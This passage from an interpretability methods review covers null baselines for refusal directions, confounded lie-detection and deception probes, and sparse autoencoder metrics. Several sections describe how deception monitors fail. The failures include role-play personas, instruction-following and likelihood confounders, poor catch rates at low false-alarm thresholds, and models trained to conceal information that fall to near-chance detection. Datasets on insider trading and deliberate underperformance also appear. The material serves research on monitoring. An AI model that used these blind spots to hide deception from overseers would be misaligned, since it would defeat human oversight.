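The cause is that activations at the decision site vary along few directions. The participation ratio measures this. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, that is, the variances along its principal directions, then

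PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10. If one direction holds 91% of the variance and nine others hold 1% each, the ratio is about 1.2. OLMo-3's activations have 4,096 entries, but their participation ratio at the decision site is 14.7.

In a space of n dimensions with equal variance in each, a random direction typically has a projection of about √(k/n) onto a k-dimensional subspace. For three dimensions out of 4,096, this is 0.03. For three out of 14.7, it is 0.45, which is about what the moral directions scored. The companion paper presents 0.45, the threshold of 0.557 and a third figure as independent estimates of the site's dimension. In the methods paper, Reblitz-Richardson rejects that reading because 0.45 is a typical value and 0.557 is a 95th percentile, and instead treats the figures as a rough consistency check.

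The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the control, which projects onto two dimensions, while the threshold appears to be for three. A threshold for two dimensions would be roughly 0.557 × √(2/3), or 0.45. This is within the control's range, so known moral directions would still be hard to tell from random ones.

To avoid this problem, researchers can record the participation ratio wherever they measure, and check that the positive control beats the null there before interpreting anything else. The ratio alone can mislead, because a projection can still have some power where the ratio is low. GPT-OSS, for example, also has a low ratio at its decision site, but its moral directions score 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48. If the control fails, researchers can measure at another position or use another measure.

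Reblitz-Richardson used another measure, the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement at the same site. On OLMo-3 it was 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. In a space of about 15 dimensions, roughly three random pairs in ten have a cosine of magnitude 0.10 or less, so this result is too weak to support Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that refusal and judgement are actively separated. The test would also miss most couplings weaker than 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that geometry alone cannot show whether moral content affects the decision.

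### A random baseline near its maximum

On Qwen, the random-direction threshold was 0.92 even when measured over whole texts. Projection fractions cannot go above 1, so a threshold this high was a warning sign that hardly any direction could exceed it. As a result, every candidate looked absent.

A single entry in Qwen's activation vector holds 59% of the total variance. Random directions with the same covariance nearly all point along that entry. The moral directions have a component there too, so random directions project strongly onto their subspace. The remedy is to standardise the activations by dividing each entry by its standard deviation. The participation ratio then rises sharply:

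| Model | Variance in the largest entry | Threshold before standardising | Participation ratio before | Participation ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.36 | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.92 | 1.0 | 39 |

An entry with 59% of the variance limits the ratio to 1/0.59², or about 2.9. Qwen's value of 1.0 implies that other large entries rise and fall with it.

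Standardising could create problems, so Reblitz-Richardson checked that it left the verdict on OLMo-3 unchanged. But on one Qwen measurement, two reasonable corrections gave opposite results. Standardising gave refusal a score of 0.20, above the comparison directions at 0.10. Removing the outlier entries instead gave it a score of 0.21, below comparison directions at 0.45 to 0.55. In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or the position, because no adjustment to the null will resolve the disagreement.

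The opposite mistake is to blame an outlier where it has no effect. Llama's largest entry holds 32% of the variance at the words of the text, but it did not distort the measurements at the decision site, where standardising moved the threshold only from 0.148 to 0.114. The 32% figure had seemed to cast doubt on every geometric result for that model until the outlier was checked at that site.

### Contributions that add up to three times the total

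An activation is a running sum to which each layer adds the outputs of its components, including attention heads, which move information between tokens. A researcher can therefore split the activation's projection onto the refusal direction into one contribution from each term in the sum. These contributions should add up to the measured projection.

In OLMo-3, the contributions summed to 3.05 times the total. The programme's check required only a ratio of at least 0.90, so this result passed. The ratio was too high because OLMo-3 rescales the output of each attention or feed-forward block before adding it to the running sum, and the calculation left this step out. Llama and Qwen add the outputs directly, so the same code gives a ratio of about 1 for them.

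For a block output x, the missing factor is

g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

where γ is a vector of learned scales and ε a small constant. With it, the ratio became 0.9999. The error had also distorted the relative contributions, because the factor differs between blocks. The share from feed-forward layers rose from 0.23 to 0.384. The programme now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. A known total makes a convenient positive control, but only if the check catches errors in both directions.

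### Readings at a ceiling and after the decision

The last two failures concern interventions. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other in matched pairs, such as help with embezzling from an employer and help with managing the employer's funds honestly. On OLMo-3, this lowered the refusal measure by an average of 0.083. On Llama, the changes went in both directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31, which looked like the result of a broken patch.

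The same patch did change Llama's moral judgements consistently, so the patch worked. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the erratic results to a ceiling effect, since Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests and the refusal rate had little room to rise. The remedy is to use requests that the model refuses about half the time.

A ceiling can also produce a very tidy result. To compare adding harmful content with removing it, Reblitz-Richardson defines

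A = (|E| − |D|) / (|E| + |D|)

where E is the effect of adding it and D the effect of removing it. A is 1 if only adding has an effect and −1 if only removing does. On GPT-OSS, the intervention was to start the model's reasoning with an argument that the request was harmful or that it was harmless. Arguments of harm turned all seven benign requests into refusals, but arguments of innocence turned none of seven harmful requests into compliance. A was exactly 1, as if the model's refusals were open to argument in one direction only.

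The confidence interval had zero width, which was a sign of the problem. It came from bootstrapping, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data, and any resample of seven zeros is again seven zeros. A standard approximation puts the upper limit on the success rate after 0 successes in 7 trials at about 3/7, or 43%. GPT-OSS also always refused the harmful requests, so an argument could have weakened a refusal without reversing it.

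GPT-OSS had too few borderline requests to test, so Reblitz-Richardson used increasingly strong arguments for complying with harmful requests. The strongest switched the model from refusing to complying on 6 of 10 requests, and on 5 of 10 in a repeat. A continuous internal measure of refusal also fell as the arguments grew stronger, but about one in five random directions moved as far, so the paper relies only on the change in behaviour.

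The remaining failure came from measuring too late in the network. At layer 16, A was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo-3, which suggested that Llama's refusals were unusually hard to undo. But patching out harmful content at layer 8, 12 or 14 did reduce refusal in Llama, with effects of −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20, compared with only −0.014 at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the layers before 16 already determine whether Llama refuses.

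At layer 12, A was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo-3. The difference between the models had shrunk from about 1.03 to 0.26, and Llama's interval, −0.47 to +0.03, included zero. The recommendation is to test a range of layers and compare the models at a depth where the intervention still works in both. This leaves the researcher some choice of layer, and the companion paper acknowledges that several would have qualified.

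### How far the evidence goes

All six cases come from one author and one research programme, and each failure appeared on one or two of the four models. The cases include only failures that someone noticed. Reblitz-Richardson has no estimate of how many the checks missed or how often they would reject a sound measurement.

An earlier paper from the programme reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Much of this gap came from differences in the overall size of the activations, and the corrected ratio was about 2. The mistake was found in a fresh rereading after publication, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the written checks would have caught it earlier.

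Sample size also limited the programme. In the companion paper, a patch restricted to the moral subspace reproduced less of the full patch's effect for refusal than for judgement. The difference was 0.21 over 42 pairs of requests, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson had calculated in advance that about 140 pairs were needed. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, the same estimate from 140 pairs would have a lower limit of about 0.06.

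Sometimes more data would not help. For one Llama comparison, the interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9 because the calculation divided by an effect that the ceiling had suppressed. The power calculation on saved data showed that no feasible number of pairs would fix this, which avoided another run. An early headline claim rested on one effect exceeding the minimum detectable effect while another fell short, but two such effects may barely differ. Reblitz-Richardson dropped the claim after comparing the effects directly.

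### Proposed reporting standards

Interpretability has no agreed standard that would make these checks routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still lists the lack of standard evaluation and reporting as an open problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) audited interpretability claims and found that 53.5% went further than their evidence, or 47.0% under a more lenient reading of the wording.

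*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that papers state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and how the evidence supports it. They would also list their assumptions in a numbered section, with what would count against each and how the conclusions change if one fails. When an ablation has no effect, a relevant assumption is that it removed the whole representation, since a representation spread over many components could survive.

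Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on such assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have found one in the body of a paper. A projection test at the decision site has the same flaw. In a smaller audit, a single coder searched the main text of ten papers and also found none.

Other proposals focus on the comparison behind a positive result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting null comparisons, uncertainty and the scope of each claim, and notes that many of these checks can reuse stored activations. Its recommended workflow does not include a positive control or a power calculation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, requires a null produced by the same fitting procedure with the variable's labels scrambled, and a record of the size of each edit to the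 activations. In one experiment, a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule for negative results, a failed test supports only the conclusion "not established" for the intervention, site and strength tested.

Reblitz-Richardson goes further on negative results, with a checklist that requires a positive control at the same position and a minimum detectable effect in the sentence that reports the absence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) already asks for a power analysis and detectable effect sizes in AI evaluations in general. A failed control can be recorded simply, as in *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), where a prediction counts as "unscoreable", and never as a pass or a fail, if the instrument fails its validity check.

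*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) would leave the details to a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. This suits a field whose methods change quickly, but it depends on people doing work that earns them little credit. The paper recommends minimal guidelines and warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

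Shared rules may also remove less disagreement than their supporters hope. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preregistered study of circuits, conclusions flipped between defensible analyses at a rate of 0.73. Standardising the metric, the single most influential choice, removed only 0.14 of that.

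## Probes that score well for the wrong reason

A probe can score higher on the model than on every random network and detect every planted signal, but still pick up a confounder instead of the labeled property. Even if it picks up the right property, the model may not use that information to produce its output.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell a model's true answers from its false ones, using data in which 95% of true answers follow the user's instruction and 95% of false answers break it. A probe that detects only instruction-following will get 95% right. Testing it on held-out examples from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because they have the same correlation. If the researcher then tests the probe on data with the relation reversed, so that 95% of true answers break the instruction and 95% of false answers follow it, its accuracy falls to 5% and its AUROC falls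 from 0.95 to 0.05.

A score near zero on the new data means that the probe still detects something other than truth very reliably. If it had lost its signal, it would score near 0.5.

### Control tasks and description length

Early researchers who used probes worried more that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. Many studies trained probes to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. A probe could do well by recognising the word "walk" and memorising that it is usually a verb, even if the network had computed nothing about grammar.

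To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word v in the vocabulary a random label C(v) and used it wherever the word appeared. For a sentence x₁, …, x_T, the correct answer to the control task is

f(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

The labels are arbitrary, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang then define

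selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared each probe's accuracy on parts of speech with its accuracy on a control task, in which each word is given a random label that the probe can only memorise. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the first could have memorised most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

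Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probes may have been more accurate only because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read.

The control task always gives a word such as "love" the same label, although in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the task trivial and unlike language, since the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's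 capacity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, using as few bits as possible. The sender splits the data into S blocks and sends the first block's labels without any help. Both sides train a probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the labels of the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the first block has t₁ examples and there are K possible labels, the total cost is

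L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | activations of block i+1)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a label to which it gives 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits. A probe that has to memorise pays full price for many labels before its predictions improve. An advantage over selectivity, according to the paper, is that researchers don't have to tune the size of the probe.

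Neither measure detects a confounder. The probe from the opening example scores 95% on its real labels and would score about 50% on new answers with random labels, so its selectivity would be high, at 45 points. It would also compress each true-or-false label from one bit to about 0.29 bits. Both measures test only whether the information a probe uses is present in the activations and easy to read, and instruction-following meets both conditions.

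### Information that the model doesn't use

Researchers can test whether a model uses a readable property by removing it and checking whether behaviour changes, a method known as amnesic probing. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, then

x′ = x − (w·x)w

is the activation x with its component along w removed. Other directions may carry the same property, so the researcher fits a new probe to the edited activations, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing. The network then finishes its run from the edited activations. If its outputs change more than they do after removing equally many random directions, the removed information mattered.

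As with any ablation, a lack of change is harder to interpret, because part of the representation may have survived. The test also doesn't rule out confounders. Deleting a direction for instruction-following would surely change what a model does, and a researcher who believed it was a direction for truth would take the change as confirmation.

Another test adds the direction instead of removing it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. One used logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates honest from deceptive examples. Another subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples from the training dataset.

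They then added each direction to the activations for an honest transcript and asked the model whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. If d is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect is

(d after adding the direction − d for honest transcripts) / (d for deceptive transcripts − d for honest transcripts)

The effect is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model now judges honest transcripts to be as deceptive as the deceptive ones. At the same calibrated strength, the difference of averages had an effect of 1.53, while the logistic regression direction had an effect of only 0.13. On one unfamiliar dataset, the regression direction pushed the model's judgement slightly the wrong way. Two probes that detect deception perfectly can therefore differ more than tenfold in how much they influence the model.

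The model's own replies on the unfamiliar datasets hardly changed with either direction. A judge model rated how deceptive they were from 1 to 10, and its average rating moved by at most 1.4 points. Each average covers only 24 replies, and Bajwa and Poesio did not compare the judge with human raters. Still, the result suggests that a direction can affect how a model classifies deception without much affecting whether it deceives.

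### Lie detectors and role-play

Confounders matter most where people want to rely on a probe's output, and lie detection is the most thoroughly tested case. A lie-detection probe reads a model's activations and predicts whether what the model says is truthful. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs.

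They wrote prompts for 15 such personas. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther, five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as an astronomer who believes that the Sun orbits the Earth. The final dataset has 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a persona's belief conflicts with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The first author checked by hand that the assistant's answers were correct and that the personas' answers weren't.

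Von Klinski and colleagues count a model as lying when it contradicts its default belief, meaning what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five assistant answers per question to determine this belief and dropped questions where the belief was wrong.

All eight probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. Some were trained using plain true and false statements, others using a model told to be honest or dishonest. One, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the model's activations while it answers that question about its previous reply. Von Klinski and colleagues also adapted the plain-statement probe to a chat format, so they report nine sets of scores for earlier probes.

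When each answer was paired with the prompt that produced it, most of these probes had AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer followed a prompt that set up a helpful assistant, and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score from the prompt alone. The true answer was also more probable in about 83% of pairs, so a probe could do well by tracking how likely the model was to produce the text. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports a similar problem in one of its test sets, where the deception label coincides almost exactly with the condition under which the responses were generated, and warns against relying on that score.

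In the shared-persona test, von Klinski and colleagues removed the clue in the prompt by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. The conspiracy theorist says in one copy that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set. The truthful answer is now less likely and out of character. On Llama, the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually rated the false answer as more truthful.

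Inserting unlikely text doesn't explain the failure. The model would never have produced the truthful answer in that context, but the false answer is just as out of place after the ordinary assistant prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after that prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

### Three datasets that reverse a confounder

To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which a suspected confounder is negatively correlated with truth.

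The likelihood dataset is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After sixteen rounds of mostly wrong answers from the model, the false answer to the next question is more likely than the true one in every test case.

In the persona-belief dataset, the model plays a character with a private false belief. For example, Nora thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt says that her reply may agree or disagree with this belief. The answer 42 is true but contradicts her belief.

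In the compliance dataset, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. The model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two candidate answers are (13) and [11].

The AUROCs for Llama, with true answers as the positives, are as follows.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
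| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
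| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Replacement probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one confounder test on Llama. Eight of the nine scored below 0.4 on compliance, most of them close to zero, as in the opening example. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but ranked every pair the wrong way round on persona belief. A large training set did not prevent failure. The probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, had by far the most training data, almost 130,000 responses.

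Von Klinski and colleagues think these confounders at least partly explain why probes fail under a shared persona. The table supports this only to a degree, because the probe that scored 0.032 on compliance still scored 0.901 in the shared-persona test, where the truthful answer also goes against the prompt. Obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character may work quite differently inside the model.

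On Gemma 4, by contrast, the "Did you lie?" probe did well on all three confounder datasets, scoring 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also separated the answers perfectly under their own prompts, but its AUROC was only 0.171 under a shared persona. Anyone using the three datasets as a checklist would have approved a probe that gets most role-play cases backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find.

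### Training a probe to ignore known confounders

The replacement probe's training data include simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, some of them negated, and questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and "Yes" is labeled honest even though it breaks the instruction. The models assign more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability to the false reply that follows the instruction, so neither obedience nor likelihood helps the probe predict these labels.

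These extra questions account for much of the improvement. Without them, the chat-format probe scored 0.885 under a shared persona and 0.105 on compliance. Adding them while keeping the same two topics raised the scores to 0.975 and 1.000.

On the Gemma models, the replacement probe scored at least 0.988 on every confounder test. Its shared-persona scores were 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. It was the only probe to score at least 0.900 on both persona tests for all three models, though an earlier probe scored higher on the shared-persona test for Gemma 3, at 0.934. Some individual scores were well below these averages, such as 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a British wizard from the Harry Potter books.

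The near-perfect confounder scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the training data directly target two of the three confounders. The persona results are better evidence because the probe's training data included no role-play, but they too cover only single answers to short questions. The models also adopted their personas in response to a prompt, and the results might differ for a model that drifts into a harmful persona over a long conversation.

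### From familiar to unfamiliar deception

Many probes are meant to detect deception in general, including concealment and misleading excuses as well as plain falsehoods. A common way to train them, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is to give a model the same true statement after two prompts, one telling it to be honest and one telling it to be deceptive. The researchers cut the statement off before the end and train the probe to identify from the remaining words which prompt preceded them.

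Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the two prompts, the statements, the layer, and the words the probe reads from. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But the training data would lead the probes to rely on the prompts in any case, because the statement is identical in each pair and only the prompts differ. If the prompts also differ in tone, or in the kind of character they suggest, a probe can learn those differences instead of the intention to deceive.

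With the standard prompts, AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one dataset to 0.374 on another, where the model had a reason to lie about facts it knew. In one example from the second dataset, the model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to answers that are out of place for the role, which would be the same sort of confounder as in the persona tests.

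The standard probe scored an average of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, scored 0.721. Picking a different probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this required seeing the results first. The paper reporting these results recommends that developers decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it, which is sensible if they know in advance what the deception will look like.

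Probes do better on a dataset they were trained on than on one they weren't. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance. The probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.606 to 0.874, while probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950.

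Yoo and Skapars conclude that the activations contained the information, but the transferred probe had learned a direction that doesn't generalise. They recovered much of the difference by restricting the probe to a few principal components, the main directions along which the role-play activations vary. With labelled target examples to guide the choice, 7 to 15 components were enough. Without labels, they asked a language model which components seemed to represent something general. This raised one insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the underperformance score only from 0.606 to 0.662. Their conclusion needs some caution because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can also exploit that dataset's confounders. A score of 0.95 shows that the labels can be read from the activations, but possibly for reasons unrelated to deception.

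### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

AUROC can make a probe look more useful than it is. Someone monitoring a deployed model can investigate only a small share of its replies, so the threshold has to be high enough that honest replies rarely exceed it. A common measure is the share of deceptive replies that a probe flags when the threshold is set to flag 1% of honest replies. The few honest replies with the highest scores determine that threshold, whereas AUROC gives all honest replies equal weight.

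Of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, the one that did best on unfamiliar data had an AUROC of 0.722 there, down from 1.000 on familiar data. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 7.5% of deceptive replies. If 100 of a model's 100,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would catch seven or eight of them at these rates and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

A probe that detects high-stakes conversations caught 94.4% of them on familiar data but only 7.3% on real conversations from another source, while its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.755. There were too few familiar deception examples to measure the same rate for deception. Even a probe with a very high AUROC can miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate and 56.8%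 at 2%.

How far performance falls on unfamiliar data depends on how that data differs from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio's deception result pools two datasets. The probe scored 0.974 on the one where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the prompts differ. It scored 0.706 on the other, where the replies differ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on the second dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model, so Bajwa and Poesio's smaller model may also explain part of the drop.

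Detection rates also depend on how researchers set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. When they corrected it, the rate fell to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports 86.7% in a separate replication on role-play data.

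Cooney and colleagues also compared models that lie because a prompt tells them to with models trained to hide something. On the trained models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to guessing, for the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both. So some of the signal survived, but the thresholds Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary requests no longer suited it.

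### What counts as a lie

All of these scores depend on correct labels, but researchers disagree about what to label as a lie. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues call this a lie because the default assistant would disagree. Cooney and colleagues call it a lie only if the model believes otherwise when it speaks, and they accept that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. The definition in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) requires an instruction to deceive, which the flat-earther prompt doesn't contain.

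Changing the definition of a lie can reverse a probe's result. In the shared-persona test, every answer that agrees with the assistant contradicts the persona. If a lie means contradicting the persona's belief, all the labels swap and an AUROC of a becomes 1 − a. The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 rises from 0.171 to 0.829, and the replacement probe falls from 0.988 to 0.012. In the version with separate prompts, this definition would leave no lies to detect, because every speaker says what it believes.

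This may explain the odd result on Gemma 4. The model answers the follow-up question under the persona prompt, and a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round has lied, since the character believes it is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They defend their definition on safety grounds, because a user who reads a falsehood sees the same content whatever the model's reason for producing it. But a monitor built on this definition would also flag a villain's lines in a story that the user asked for. Natarajan and colleagues point out that developers would prefer probes that don't flag harmless role-play.

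*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to measure the difference between playing a role and believing it. It compares how truth probes respond to claims that people of a persona's era believed and to claims that were false even by that era's standards. Von Klinski and colleagues object that the user supplies these claims, so it is unclear whether the model would make them itself.

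In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) set a stricter standard by focusing on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice probably doesn't qualify. It may only have learned a reflex, like a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it let out before. To distinguish strategic deception from a reflex, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to think about its listener and see whether it adapts. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic.

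Researchers can avoid the question of motive by looking only for statements that a model believes to be false, but they still have to establish what the model believes, and a prompt can change that. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of publicly available models that had been trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a model has learned to deny something without believing it, a probe that detects no lie may be right, but the benchmark would count the result as a miss.

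How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. A probe that only selects replies for a closer look can be useful even if it tracks something that often accompanies lying. Cooney and colleagues consider this use plausible for current probes, but they consider it far out of reach to use one as proof that a model doesn't secretly hold some goal. Testing a probe for that purpose requires reliably labeled lies, and labeling a lie means showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore include only lies that another method has already exposed.

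## Sparse autoencoders: known features, quality scores and what they miss

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid the labelling problem by learning from activations alone. But this means nobody has a list of correct features to compare the latents with. Researchers instead judge an SAE largely by numbers they can compute from the SAE and the network.

### Scores that need no ground truth

A new SAE usually comes with its explained variance and three other numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. The dead-latent rate is the share of latents that never activate on a large sample of text. For the last number, researchers replace the network's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the network finish its run, and measure how well it still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, express this as "loss recovered":

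(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the network's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero.

A poor score on any of these metrics can show that an SAE is broken, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it works. Low explained variance or loss recovered means the latents leave out much of what the activation carries, and many dead latents mean wasted capacity.

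Loss recovered can look high simply because zeroing an activation raises the loss so much. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. The score is (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0) = 0.95, even though the reconstruction has reduced the probability that the network typically gives to the correct next token by about 40%.

L0 measures only sparsity, and in several designs the researcher sets it directly. Nobody knows how many features a language model has active at once, so there is no known correct value to aim for. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues consider a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, like a lookup table, but would explain nothing.

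SAEs with random parts also score well on some of these measures. Korznikov and colleagues found that 0.1% of the latents in fully trained SAEs were dead, compared with 0.5% in SAEs with random decoders and 1% in SAEs with random encoders. When they substituted the reconstructions into the network, an SAE whose directions were kept close to their random starting values did about as well as a fully trained basic ReLU SAE.

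Reconstruction quality also stabilizes with much less training data than the latents need. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was only modestly lower than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. But in one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched a reference feature at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

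The 29% shows that a dictionary can still be changing a great deal after its reconstruction score has almost stopped moving. It isn't the share of features that are correct, because the reference SAE isn't ground truth, and two full-length runs with different random seeds also disagree on many features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features if training finds the best solution and only one dictionary is best. More data cannot settle whether only one dictionary is best, which is the identifiability question again.

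### Building activations from known features

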